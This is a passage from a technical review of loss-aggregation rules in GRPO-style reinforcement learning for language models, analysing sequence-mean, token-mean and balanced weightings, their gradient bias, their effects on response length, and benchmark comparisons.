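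The effective rewards are $-0.9/100 = -0.009$ for the incorrect answer, $0.1/1 = 0.1$ for the short correct answer and $0.1/100 = 0.001$ for the long correct answer. Their probability-weighted average is 0.0099. The expected update to each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its effective reward and this average. For the long correct answer this is $0.8 \times (0.001 - 0.0099) = -0.00712$.

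| Answer | Probability | Length | Gradient of success rate | Expected sequence-mean update | Resulting change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.1 | 100 | −0.09 | −0.00189 | +0.00031 |
| Correct, short | 0.1 | 1 | +0.01 | +0.00901 | +0.00140 |
| Correct, long | 0.8 | 100 | +0.08 | −0.00712 | −0.00171 |

The last column gives the change for a small step, per unit of step size. The true gradient raises the logits of both correct answers. The sequence-mean update raises only the short one's logit, because the long correct answer's effective reward is below average. It lowers the long answer's logit by almost four times as much as the incorrect answer's, since the long answer is much more probable. Most of the probability the long answer loses goes to the short correct answer, but some goes to the incorrect one, so the success rate falls by 0.00031.

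Larger groups don't help, because the group size $G$ affects the expected update only through the factor $1-1/G$, which is positive for every group of at least two.

The outcome depends on how much the two correct answers differ in length. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the long answers' length to the short answer's. With the probabilities above, the change in the success rate has the same sign as

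$$1.46 - 0.046\,(\kappa - 1),$$

which is negative when $\kappa$ exceeds $753/23 \approx 32.7$. If the long answers have 100 tokens, the short correct one must therefore have three or fewer.

To see how unusual these probabilities are, Schwab checked 1,176 combinations on a regular grid. The expected update never lowered the success rate at length ratios of 10 or less. It lowered it for 3 combinations at a ratio of 20, for 104 at a ratio of 50, and for 156 (about 13%) at a ratio of 100. He cautions that the share of a grid does not estimate how often this happens in real tasks. Token limits as high as DAPO's make ratios of this size possible.

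Schwab proves that the sequence-mean update in the same example is not the gradient of any fixed function, because the baseline changes with the success rate. Replacing that baseline with $\mathbb{E}[R/T]/\mathbb{E}[1/T]$ gives the update a fixed objective, which is the ratio itself. This ratio is a success rate that weights each answer by the inverse of its length. It is already 0.99 in the example because the one-token answer has most of the weight.

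### Limits of the counterexample

A biased update need not be harmful, and Schwab gives a condition under which this one is not. (A theorem by Ding and colleagues, which he cites, concerns the separate matter of whether a rule can be unbiased and neutral to length at once.) For rewards of 0 and 1, he splits the expected update into two parts:

$$c\,\nabla J + J(1-J)\,(C_+ - C_-), \qquad c = (1-J)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{T}\,\middle|\,\text{correct}\right] + J\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{T}\,\middle|\,\text{incorrect}\right].$$

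Here $C_+$ is the covariance between inverse length and score among correct responses, and $C_-$ is the same covariance among incorrect ones. The factor $c$ is always positive. If all correct responses have one length and all incorrect responses have another, both covariances are zero and the expected update is a positive multiple of the true gradient.

The sequence-mean rule can follow the gradient of expected reward on average even when it weights tokens in correct and incorrect responses very differently. Suppose that every correct response to a question has 100 tokens, every incorrect one has 1,000, and half are correct. In any single group, the rule gives tokens in correct responses ten times the weight, and its update generally differs in direction from the constant-divisor update. But its average update over all groups is $0.0055\,(1-1/G)\,\nabla J$, which has exactly the right direction.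 This is because the average score is $\nabla J/J$ for correct responses and $-\nabla J/(1-J)$ for incorrect ones. Both are multiples of $\nabla J$, so weighting them differently changes only the size of the average update. Any error in the expected direction for a single question must therefore come from length differences among the correct responses or among the incorrect ones.

The condition applies to each question separately. In a batch, $c$ differs between questions, which changes their relative weights. If all responses to a question have the same length $T$, then $c = 1/T$. For two questions with equal gradients, the one with 1,000-token answers therefore has one tenth the influence of the one with 100-token answers.

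The result also depends on how the optimiser turns a gradient into a step. An ordinary gradient step measures the size of a change in the parameters themselves, while a natural-gradient step measures it by the effect on the probabilities. Schwab proves that if the model can adjust the probability of every response freely and each response is always graded the same way, the natural-gradient version of the sequence-mean update never lowers the success rate, to first order. In his three-answer example, this update changes the probabilities by $-0.00189$, $+0.00901$ and $-0.00712$, so the incorrect answer becomes less probable.

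A language model cannot adjust each response independently, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Schwab shows that the guarantee can then fail. He keeps the three answers but gives the model a single parameter, which moves the three logits in the proportions $-9$, 1 and 8, the same proportions as the true gradient. Raising the parameter therefore raises the success rate, but the natural-gradient version of the sequence-mean update lowers the success rate.

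Schwab also simulated training from start to finish, and the results are less favourable to the unbiased rule. His policy has nine parameters and faces three equally common types of task. It can finish at once, for a reward of 1, or take a longer path of 50, 100 or 150 steps, depending on the task type. Some long paths use a tool and can earn up to 1, while others involve a revision and mostly earn much less. At the start, the policy finishes at once 10% of the time and uses the tool 80% of the time, and the average reward is 0.855. He ran each method 32 times, with 8,192 sampled paths per run in batches of 32, and scaled the methods so that their first expected updates had the same size.

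After 512 paths, the plain policy gradient had raised the average reward by 0.0213, while dividing by length had lowered it by 0.0036. By the end, however, the run with length division had the higher average reward, at 0.9714 compared with 0.9546 for the plain policy gradient. Batches of 64 gave similar figures. At half and at double the step size, length division again lowered the reward early on but finished with the higher reward. Using an exact baseline for each task type made almost no difference.

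One likely reason for the recovery is that the shortest path here also has the highest reward, so a rule that strongly promotes short successful paths does well once it gets past the early loss. The same preference has no such benefit in tasks where the best answers are long. Schwab presents the simulation, which involves no language model, as a demonstration of the mechanism rather than a representative benchmark. It does show that a rule with the right initial direction may not have the highest reward after a fixed number of samples.

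Schwab proposes a statistic that a developer could use to check whether a real training run is in the harmful regime. It estimates, without bias, how the expected update would change the reward. In the three-answer example, it had the correct sign 75% of the time with 32 samples and 95% with 512. The obvious alternative, which estimates the true gradient and the update from the same samples, has the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49. Both calculations require the scores of individual responses, which take a lot of computation and storage for a large model.

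### The token-mean rule

The token-mean rule divides the summed token losses by the number of sampled tokens. *DAPO* justifies this divisor by how it weights each token, but does not derive the expected update. The derivation here uses the standard expansion for a ratio of two averages.

Suppose one divisor covers $n$ responses. Let $\bar g$ be the average of $A_i S_i$ over these responses and $\bar T$ their average length. The update is $\bar g/\bar T$. For any given set of responses, it has the same direction as the constant-divisor update. The bias arises only in the average over many sets, because those with fewer tokens get more weight. If $\mu$ is the expected length, then approximately

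$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar g}{\bar T}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\mu}\left[\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar T)}{\mu^2}\right)\mathbb{E}[\bar g] - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar g,\bar T)}{\mu}\right].$$

The variance only changes the size of the update. The covariance can change its direction. For a single question with $n = G$ responses, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar g,\bar T) = \frac{1}{G}\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\mathbb{E}\big[(R-J)(T-\mu)\,S\big].$$

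Because of its minus sign, this term acts like an extra reward for correct responses that are shorter than average and for incorrect responses that are longer than average. The sequence-mean rule has the same kind of bias. When lengths stay close to their average, $1/T$ is approximately $1/\mu - (T-\mu)/\mu^2$, so the sequence-mean update contains the same term without the factor $1/G$. The token-mean rule's bias is therefore smaller by a factor of $G$, the number of responses.

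Schwab's three answers illustrate the size of this bias. A group of two is useful only if one answer is correct and the other is not. Such a group has 101 tokens if the correct answer is the short one and 200 if it is the long one. Pairs with the short correct answer therefore have $200/101 \approx 1.98$ times the weight they should have relative to pairs with the long one. In larger groups, the remaining responses dilute the difference.

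| Responses that share a divisor | Excess weight of the short correct answer relative to the long one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 16 | 7% |
| 512 | 0.2% |

The last row assumes 32 groups of 16, all for questions with these same three outcomes. Even with two responses, the token-mean rule avoids the failure of the sequence-mean rule here, because every useful group lowers the logit of the incorrect answer and raises the logits of the correct answers it contains. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the direction of these updates.

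Real batches mix different questions, so the covariance also reflects differences between them. The part due to these differences shrinks as the number of independently drawn questions grows. *GRZO* (2026), a paper on training models without computing gradients directly, reports a similar result. Its method divides each update by a standard deviation taken from the same batch. The paper notes that the learning rate cannot absorb this divisor, because it is random and correlated with the update, and puts its relative effect on the order of one over the batch size.

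Zheng and colleagues classify both the token-mean and sequence-mean rules as length normalisation that biases the objective. This is correct, since both divisors depend on the sampled lengths, but the bias is hundreds of times smaller when the divisor covers 512 responses than when it covers one.

### A separate divisor for each question

DAPO's printed formula uses a separate token total for each question, and here the bias does not disappear with more data. As a group grows, its average length approaches the expected length $\mu_q$ for that question $q$. The error within the question vanishes, and the expected update approaches

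$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{\nabla J_q}{\mu_q}\right],$$

where $J_q$ is the expected reward on the question. Each question's gradient has the right direction, but the code divides it by that question's average length. Question A, whose answers average 400 tokens against 100 for question B, therefore has a quarter of its proper influence relative to question B. Sampling more answers per question does not change this, and neither does adding more questions to the batch.

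Using a separate divisor for each question can reverse the direction of an update when the same parameter change helps one question and hurts another. Suppose the success rate on question A has derivative 1 with respect to some parameter, and the success rate on question B has derivative -0.5. The sum is positive, so following the true gradient raises the parameter. If the divisors are 400 for A and 100 for B, the sum becomes $1/400 - 0.5/100 = -0.0025$, and the update lowers the parameter. A single divisor for the whole batch keeps the correct sign. When the questions don't conflict in this way, separate divisors mainly slow learning on questions with long answers.

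These may well be the hard problems. Liu and colleagues measured the length of responses to 500 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. Incorrect responses averaged 8,206 characters and correct ones 4,965. The researchers suggest that harder problems require longer reasoning and produce more errors. If so, a separate divisor takes weight away from difficult problems. Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this by giving more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, but it adds to the imbalance by also giving more weight to easy problems that the model almost always solves.

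### Changes in scale as answers grow longer

With a large batch and a single divisor, the token-mean update is close to $\nabla J/\mu$, apart from the factor $1-1/G$. The multiplier $1/\mu$ is positive but falls as answers grow longer. Under plain gradient descent, this would act like a gradual cut in the learning rate.

The effect between neighbouring updates is small. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) analyses a related case in which a student model learns from a teacher on text the student wrote. The training code divides by a token count from the preceding batch. This divisor is fixed before the current responses exist, so its sampling noise is independent of theirs. In a large batch, the remaining difference in scale is $\mu_k/\mu_{k-1} - 1$, where $\mu_k$ is the expected length at step $k$. If answers grow by 1% between steps, the update is 1% too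 large.

AdamW removes most of the effect of multiplying the gradient by a constant, because it divides by the gradient's recent size. The proof by Fontana and colleagues excludes losses with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, since scaling up the rewards would weaken the penalty relative to them. Changing $K$ does not cause this problem in code that averages the penalty along with the token losses, because the divisor then scales both equally.

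AdamW only partly cancels the factor when it changes during training. With common settings, its running average of the gradient covers roughly the last 10 updates, and its running average of the squared gradient covers roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the average answer length doubles after 200 updates and everything else stays the same. The gradient is then half as large, and plain gradient descent would take steps half as long from then on. After another 200 updates, AdamW's steps are about 65% of their earlier length, because the average of the squares still includes many of the larger gradients. The steps return to full length only after a few thousand updates, and training may end before then.

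*Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) compares a token-mean loss with a fixed-constant loss for speech models trained on ordinary prediction. It likewise warns that the ratio of two loss coefficients is not the ratio of the resulting AdamW updates.

AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient after the code has combined the responses, so it cannot correct an error in the relative weight of responses or questions. The distortions from the sequence-mean rule and from separate divisors remain. AdamW also scales each parameter differently, which changes the direction of the step even when the gradient is unbiased. "Unbiased" therefore describes the gradient that the optimiser receives. Schwab notes that an adaptive optimiser with momentum need not move the parameters along that gradient.

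## What each rule does to the length of answers

Language models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its training, and many researchers took this as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that division by response length may explain part of the growth. Other researchers blame the token-mean rule for long answers, and some expect the sequence-mean rule to make answers shorter. Each effect can occur under different conditions.

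### The length argument against the sequence-mean rule

The sequence-mean rule gives each response an effective reward of $(R-b)/T$. With the baseline $b$ held fixed, a greater length $T$ reduces both the gain from a correct answer and the penalty on an incorrect one. The rule therefore favors short correct answers most, followed by long correct, long incorrect and short incorrect ones. If training moves probability toward answers with a higher effective reward, correct answers should get shorter and incorrect ones longer, as Liu and colleagues conclude.

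The average length could still rise or fall, depending on which pressure is stronger. Suppose that answers to a question have either 200 or 1,000 tokens, and that the two lengths are equally common among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The table compares a hard question, which the model gets right 20% of the time, with an easy one, which it gets right 80% of the time.

| Answer | Hard question: effective reward | Hard question: share of answers | Easy question: effective reward | Easy question: share of answers |
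|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +0.0040 | 10% | +0.0010 | 40% |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0008 | 10% | +0.0002 | 40% |
| Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | −0.0002 | 40% | −0.0008 | 10% |
| Incorrect, 200 tokens | −0.0010 | 40% | −0.0040 | 10% |

On the hard question, a correct answer gains 0.0032 by being short and an incorrect one gains 0.0008 by being long, but incorrect answers are four times as common. Multiplying each gain by the frequency of that kind of answer gives a pressure of 0.00064 in both directions. The easy question gives the same two products because the gains and the frequencies are both swapped.

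The balance shifts because the two pressures act on different numbers of answers. If the model has a separate logit for each of the four kinds of answer, as in Schwab's three-answer example, a small step on the expected update raises the share of short answers among the correct ones by 0.00008 per unit of step size and lowers their share among the incorrect ones by the same amount. On the hard question, four fifths of the answers are incorrect, so the overall share of short answers falls by 0.000048 and the average length rises. On the easy question, the share rises by the same amount and the average length falls. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* likewise states that low accuracy leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones. It describes the effect as small in ordinary GRPO because correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to the gradient.

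This calculation assumes the model can change the length of its correct and incorrect answers separately, but the model has no access to its grade while it is writing. If a single tendency determines the length of all answers to the question, the two pressures of 0.00064 push it in opposite directions and cancel at any success rate. For Liu and colleagues' prediction to hold in full, the model must be able to detect, to some extent, that an answer is going wrong. That is plausible for the gibberish and repetition in DAPO's very long responses, which are much more common in incorrect answers than in correct ones.

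Some measurements fit the prediction. *R$^2$PO* (2026) compares answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. The average incorrect answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that with the sequence-mean rule, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's incorrect answers tend to be longer than its correct ones. Neither result shows that the averaging rule is the cause, because the set of questions a model gets wrong changes as it improves. If the questions it still gets wrong are harder, incorrect answers get longer on average under any rule.

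### Is the loss lower for a long wrong answer?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that Liu and colleagues consider only the denominator. A longer response also has more token losses, so the numerator grows too. This is right for the value of the loss. On the first update after sampling, every token loss equals $-A$, so the mean is also $-A$ at any length. A wrong answer therefore does not get a lower loss by being longer, although *R$^2$PO* describes incorrect answers as growing in order to minimise token-level penalties.

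The objection does not affect the argument about gradients. The extra terms in a long response belong to other tokens, so they do not restore the weight each token loses when the loss is divided by the response's length. One of Fatemi and colleagues' own theorems relies on this. They compare two correct responses, one short and one long, that have the same advantage but different first tokens. If the first tokens are equally probable and otherwise comparable, the gradient on the short response's first token is larger by the ratio of the lengths. For responses of 100 and 300 tokens, it is three times as large. Weighting all tokens equally removes this difference.

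In PPO with a learned value network, the loss on a wrong answer can fall as the answer gets longer. With common settings, the final reward mainly affects the advantages of about the last 20 tokens, so the summed loss stays roughly constant while the divisor grows with the answer's length. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of $-0.5$. The loss fell as the answers grew. With GRPO on unsolvable problems, the policy loss stayed at zero because all answers in a group had the same reward.

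### Equal rewards, unequal reinforcement

Under the sequence-mean rule, training can strengthen one answer more than another that earned the same reward. Suppose that, of the two correct answers to question A, the 100-token one is a lucky guess and the 300-token one includes a check of the result. Both get the same reward, but each token of the guess gets three times the weight. If this happens over many updates, the model will guess more and check less, even though guessing never earned a higher reward than checking.

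Among incorrect answers, dividing each answer's loss by its length favours long answers over short ones. A developer who finds that a habit became stronger during training therefore can't conclude that the grader gave it higher scores. The habit may only have been more common in short correct answers or in long incorrect ones.

The inequality also affects openings that only some of the answers share. Fontana and colleagues prove that such an opening contributes its gradient times the sum of $c_i A_i$ to the update, where the sum is over the answers that start with it and $c_i$ is the token weight.

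Suppose that two answers to question A, the correct one of 100 tokens and the incorrect one of 1,000, open by setting up an equation. The other two, the correct one of 300 tokens and the incorrect one of 200, open by trying small cases. Each opening led to one success and one failure, so with equal token weights the push on both is zero. Under the sequence-mean rule, the pushes are

$$0.5\left(\frac{1}{400}-\frac{1}{4{,}000}\right)\approx +0.0011 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\left(\frac{1}{1{,}200}-\frac{1}{800}\right)\approx -0.0002.$$

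The update makes opening with the equation more likely and opening with small cases less likely, although both led to correct answers equally often. In a single group this may be chance. It persists over many groups if correct answers are regularly shorter than incorrect ones after one opening but not the other.

The opening tokens of an answer matter more than most others because every later token depends on them. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the sequence-mean rule implicitly encourages shorter outputs, even when length is unrelated to quality. They add that a developer might use this effect to control verbosity.

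With equal weights, the contributions of correct and incorrect answers at a shared position are guaranteed to cancel exactly only on the first update after sampling. The ratio between the token's current and original probability is the same for all answers at that position. Once this ratio rises above the clipping limit, the correct answers stop contributing there, while the incorrect ones keep lowering the token's probability.

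The cancellation may extend beyond shared openings. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's probability before and after single GRPO steps. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability fell although the advantage was positive, or rose although it was negative. To explain this, the researchers approximate how much an update on one token changes the probability of another. The effect is large mainly when both are the same word or word piece, the model's internal states at the two positions are similar, and the model gave both a low probability. For two occurrences with probabilities $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$, the effect is proportional to $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$. This factor is 0.49 if both probabilities are 0.3 and 0.0025 if both are 0.95.

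Words equally common in correct and incorrect answers would then receive opposite pushes that largely cancel, leaving a net push on words more typical of correct answers. This would give the model some information about which tokens mattered, even though all tokens in an answer share one advantage. As evidence, Cheng and colleagues continued many answers from different points and found that the tokens GRPO had made more probable led to higher rewards than those it had made less probable. Their derivation weights all tokens equally. With division by response length, the pushes would cancel less completely whenever correct and incorrect answers differ in length.

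### The token-mean rule and average lengths

The token-mean rule gives a different kind of imbalance. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. Each correct response has advantage $(G-k)/G$, and each incorrect one has $-k/G$. Let $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ be the average lengths of the correct and incorrect responses, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the averages of the log-probability gradients over all their tokens. The correct responses contain $k\bar T_+$ tokens and the incorrect ones $(G-k)\bar T_-$, so the update is

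$$-\nabla L_{\text{tok}} = \frac{k(G-k)}{G\,N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar g_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar g_-\right).$$

Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. In question A, the correct side has 25% of the weight and the incorrect side has 75%, compared with 50% each under the sequence-mean rule.

*EviRover* derives the imbalance for rewards of any size. The sum of $A_i T_i$ over the group equals $G$ times the covariance between length and advantage. The negative terms can therefore outweigh the positive ones even if long responses fail no more often than short ones, as long as the worst failures are long. Lowering the probability of a likely token spreads that probability over the alternatives, so according to *EviRover*, too much weight on failures could make the model's choices more random. The paper considers this a particular risk for models that use tools, because failed searches and repeated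 attempts make their responses longer.

*EviRover* argues that there is no general reason for a response to get a larger update merely because it has more tokens. The policy gradient does give a reason, because a response's score is a sum over all its tokens. The unbiased rule, which divides by a constant, has the same imbalance.

Token weight also exaggerates how much the incorrect side contributes on average. Multiplying the expected scores of correct and incorrect responses, $\nabla J/J$ and $-\nabla J/(1-J)$, by the advantages and the frequencies gives

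$$J(1-J)\,\frac{\nabla J}{J} = (1-J)\,\nabla J \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-J)(-J)\left(-\frac{\nabla J}{1-J}\right) = J\,\nabla J.$$

At a success rate of 50%, correct and incorrect responses therefore each contribute half of the expected gradient, even if the incorrect ones have three times as many tokens. Sign-length coupling does not by itself bias the expected update, so rebalancing the two groups needs another justification, such as noise or the behaviour of the optimiser.

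### Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called Balanced Aggregation. It averages the token losses separately over the correct and incorrect responses, then weights each average by the number of responses on that side:

$$L_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\ \text{incorrect}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t},$$

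where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens on the two sides. In question A, every token in a correct answer has weight 1/800 and every token in an incorrect answer has weight 1/2,400. Each side has half of the total weight, as under the sequence-mean rule, but the 300-token correct answer has three times the response weight of the 100-token one. For rewards other than 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues give a version that balances total advantage instead of the number of responses.

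Balanced Aggregation avoids much of the sequence-mean rule's bias. In a large group, it divides the correct side's contribution by the expected length $\mu_+$ of correct responses, and the incorrect side's by $\mu_-$. Apart from any division by the standard deviation, the expected update for one question approaches

$$\left(\frac{1-J}{\mu_+}+\frac{J}{\mu_-}\right)\nabla J,$$

which has the right direction. The factor differs between questions, so questions with long answers still lose influence. In small groups the method can come close to the sequence-mean rule. If only one response is correct, its tokens have weight $1/(G\,T_i)$, exactly as under that rule, so a short lucky success on a hard question gets a higher weight per token than a long success would.

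Huang and colleagues compared the three rules inside DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, and Qwen3-1.7B, with a limit of 8,192. They trained each model on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Each run took 500 steps, with 128 questions per batch and 16 responses per question. They evaluated the models on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with eight sampled answers per problem.

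The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, in percent. "Mean" is the average accuracy of the eight answers and "best" is the accuracy of the best of the eight. "Peak" is the highest value during training and "last" is the value at the final step. Bold marks the highest figure in each row.

| Model and training data | Measure | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | Mean, peak | 35.78 | 35.95 | **36.34** |
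| | Best, peak | 48.21 | 48.69 | **48.96** |
| | Mean, last | **34.46** | 33.64 | 34.24 |
| | Best, last | 45.98 | 44.34 | **46.27** |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | Mean, peak | **49.47** | 48.76 | 49.28 |
| | Best, peak | 59.90 | 60.58 | **60.86** |
| | Mean, last | 44.81 | 43.60 | **46.95** |
| | Best, last | 55.22 | 56.08 | **58.61** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | Mean, peak | 34.05 | **35.39** | 34.23 |
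| | Best, peak | 46.97 | **47.68** | 47.50 |
| | Mean, last | 31.72 | 32.92 | **33.19** |
| | Best, last | 43.60 | **45.27** | 44.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | Mean, peak | 48.12 | 48.42 | **48.79** |
| | Best, peak | 59.50 | 60.53 | **60.94** |
| | Mean, last | 46.14 | 43.49 | **46.40** |
| | Best, last | **57.30** | 55.57 | 55.50 |

Balanced Aggregation has the highest figure in 10 of the 16 rows, and the other two rules each have the highest in three. On Polaris with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token-mean rule has the highest figure in three of the four comparisons. In the last row, Balanced Aggregation ranks third.

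Its advantage is mostly at the end of training. Averaged over the four settings, its peak mean accuracy is 42.2%, against 42.1% for the token-mean rule and 41.9% for the sequence-mean rule. At the last step, its average is 40.2%, against 38.4% for token-mean and 39.3% for sequence-mean. The gain in final accuracy is more credible than the gain in peak accuracy, because the table has no error bars and many of the gaps are below one percentage point.

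Huang and colleagues conclude that the token-mean rule works better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sequence-mean rule works better for Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute this to differences in response length. Lengths varied more in the Qwen2.5 runs, which makes it more harmful to weight all responses equally. The length gap between correct and incorrect responses was larger in the Qwen3 runs, which makes sign-length coupling stronger. The scores only partly support this pattern. The expected rule has the higher mean accuracy in three of four comparisons for each model, but if best-of-eight scores are also counted, each rule scores higher in half of the comparisons on Qwen3-1.7B. The models also differ in size, family and token limit, so a comparison of only two models cannot establish that the length statistics are the cause.

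The paper also presents the training loss as evidence. The loss stayed far above zero under the token-mean rule and close to zero under the other two. But on the first update after sampling, the token-mean loss of a group is $-\sum_i A_i T_i/N$, which is 0.25 for question A, and the other two losses are zero by construction. The positive loss therefore confirms that incorrect responses were longer, but it does not show that the gradient was wrong.

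### When each rule lengthens answers

We can compare how the rules affect length using a simple model. Suppose a language model ends its answer with the same probability $h$ at every position, and training can change only $h$, through a single logit. The average length is then $1/h$. In a response of length $T$, the end token contributes $1-h$ to the score for this logit. Each of the other $T-1$ tokens contributes $-h$, because the model could have ended there but continued. The total is $1-hT$, which is positive for responses shorter than average and negative for longer ones.

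If all tokens have equal weight, the update is proportional to

$$\sum_i A_i(1-hT_i) = -h\sum_i A_i T_i,$$

because the advantages add up to zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, the token-mean and constant-divisor rules therefore shorten answers when incorrect responses are longer on average than correct ones, and lengthen them in the opposite case. Balanced Aggregation changes the length in the same direction. For the sequence-mean rule, the corresponding sum is

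$$\sum_i A_i\left(\frac{1}{T_i}-h\right) = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{T_i}.$$

This rule shortens answers when the average of $1/T$ is higher among correct responses than among incorrect ones. That average depends mostly on the shortest responses, so the rules can have different effects on length.

| Correct lengths | Incorrect lengths | Token-mean or constant divisor | Sequence-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 300 | 200 and 1,000 | Shorter | Shorter |
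| 600 and 1,000 | 200 and 400 | Longer | Longer |
| 400 and 400 | 100 and 1,000 | Shorter | Longer |
| 100 and 1,000 | 400 and 400 | Longer | Shorter |

When correct answers have 400 tokens and incorrect ones have 100 and 1,000, the sequence-mean rule penalises the short incorrect answer ten times as much per token as the long one. This lengthens answers, as Liu and colleagues fear, while equal token weights shorten them. When the correct answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens and the incorrect ones have 400, the sequence-mean rule gives the long correct answer little credit per token, which shortens answers. *Learning When to Think* uses the token-mean rule because of this concern.

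Incorrect answers are usually longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues report average lengths of 3,518 tokens for correct answers and 11,519 for incorrect answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics benchmark. For Microsoft's Phi-4 on multiple-choice science questions, the averages are 383 and 406. These averages combine easy and hard questions, whereas the answers compared within a group are all to the same question. If incorrect answers to the same question also tend to be longer, weighting tokens equally should generally shorten answers.

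*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) claims the opposite, that the token-mean rule rewards length regardless of correctness and the sequence-mean rule removes this bias. Long responses do have more influence under the token-mean rule, but that influence is negative when they are wrong. Verma also says the penalty on a long wrong answer is spread thinly over its tokens, but this happens under the sequence-mean rule he recommends, not the token-mean rule. He says Dr. GRPO was built to remove the bias he describes, but Dr. GRPO, like the token-mean rule, gives all tokens equal weight. He advises switching to the sequence-mean rule when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. This can help if long answers are the more successful ones, but if the growth comes from long failures, the switch weakens the penalty on each of their tokens.

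Fatemi and colleagues also prove that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the end token, and they regard this as sufficient to encourage longer responses. But the theorem covers only the end token, and the many tokens at which the model continued can outweigh it in a long response. In the model above, with an average length of 400, a failed response of 1,000 tokens has score $1-1{,}000/400=-1.5$. Multiplying this by its advantage of $-0.5$ gives $+0.75$, so ending becomes more likely. A failed response of 200 tokens gives $-0.25$, which encourages longer answers.

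According to *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), answers should lengthen early in training, when GRPO mostly encounters negative rewards. A large number of failures is not enough to cause this. With one correct response in a group of 16, the success has advantage 0.9375 and the 15 failures have $-0.0625$ each, so the advantages sum to zero. The prediction is reasonable for the sequence-mean rule if the model can adjust the length of its failing answers separately, as in the hard-question example.

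Clipping can upset the balance between correct and incorrect responses. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, averages the change in log-probability over a whole response and clips entire responses instead of single tokens. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, the usual clipping limits remove more incorrect responses than correct ones, so the remaining advantages no longer add up to zero. With division by response length, the surplus of correct responses pushes the model toward short answers, even if length is unrelated to correctness. For example, if lengths of 100 and 1,000 are equally common, the average of $1/T$ is 0.0055, while the per-token probability of ending, $h$, is 1/550, or about 0.0018. Training on correct responses therefore makes ending more likely on average. With equal token weights, this effect averages to zero.

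The paper reports that training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GSPO on general science questions produced such a collapse in length. Under the same settings, GRPO made the answers longer. When the training data also included DAPO's harder mathematics problems, answers grew under GSPO as well, which the paper attributes to the more complex reasoning those problems require. The effect of the rewards on length can therefore outweigh the effect of the averaging rule.

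## Gradient noise and the weightings proposed to reduce it

The constant-divisor rule gives the right update on average, but each training step uses only one batch of sampled responses, so its update can be far from that average. This noise slows or destabilises training. Long responses have the noisiest gradients, and the token-mean and constant-divisor rules give those responses the most weight. Several research groups have therefore tried to reduce the noise by changing either the weights or the baseline.

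### Why long responses are noisier

The score $S$ of a response is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a longer response adds up more random terms. Given the text so far, the next token's gradient averages to zero over the tokens the model might choose, for the same reason that the whole score does. The gradients of two different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected squared size of the score is the sum of the tokens' expected squared sizes. If every token contributes about the same amount, the score of a 1,000-token response has ten times the variance of the score of a 100-token response, and typically lies $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as far from its average of zero.

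Multiplying the score by the advantage complicates this, because the advantage depends on the whole response. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) ignore the resulting correlations and assume that the variance of $A_i S_i$ is $V\,T_i$, with the same constant $V$ for every response.

To check this, the researchers at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University had Qwen2.5-7B write 128 responses to one randomly chosen mathematics question. They computed the gradient for each response and its squared distance from the mean gradient. For the attention weights in the model's last layer, the squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length. They found the same pattern in two further examples from the last layer, and in the attention and feed-forward weights of the 14th layer.

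A constant $V$ is a reasonable assumption when about half of the responses are correct, because all advantages then have about the same size. It is a poor assumption for hard questions. If only one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 15 times the size of each incorrect response's, and its squared advantage is 225 times as large. A correct response of 100 tokens then contributes over 20 times as much variance as an incorrect one of 1,000 tokens.

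### Relative noise under the three rules

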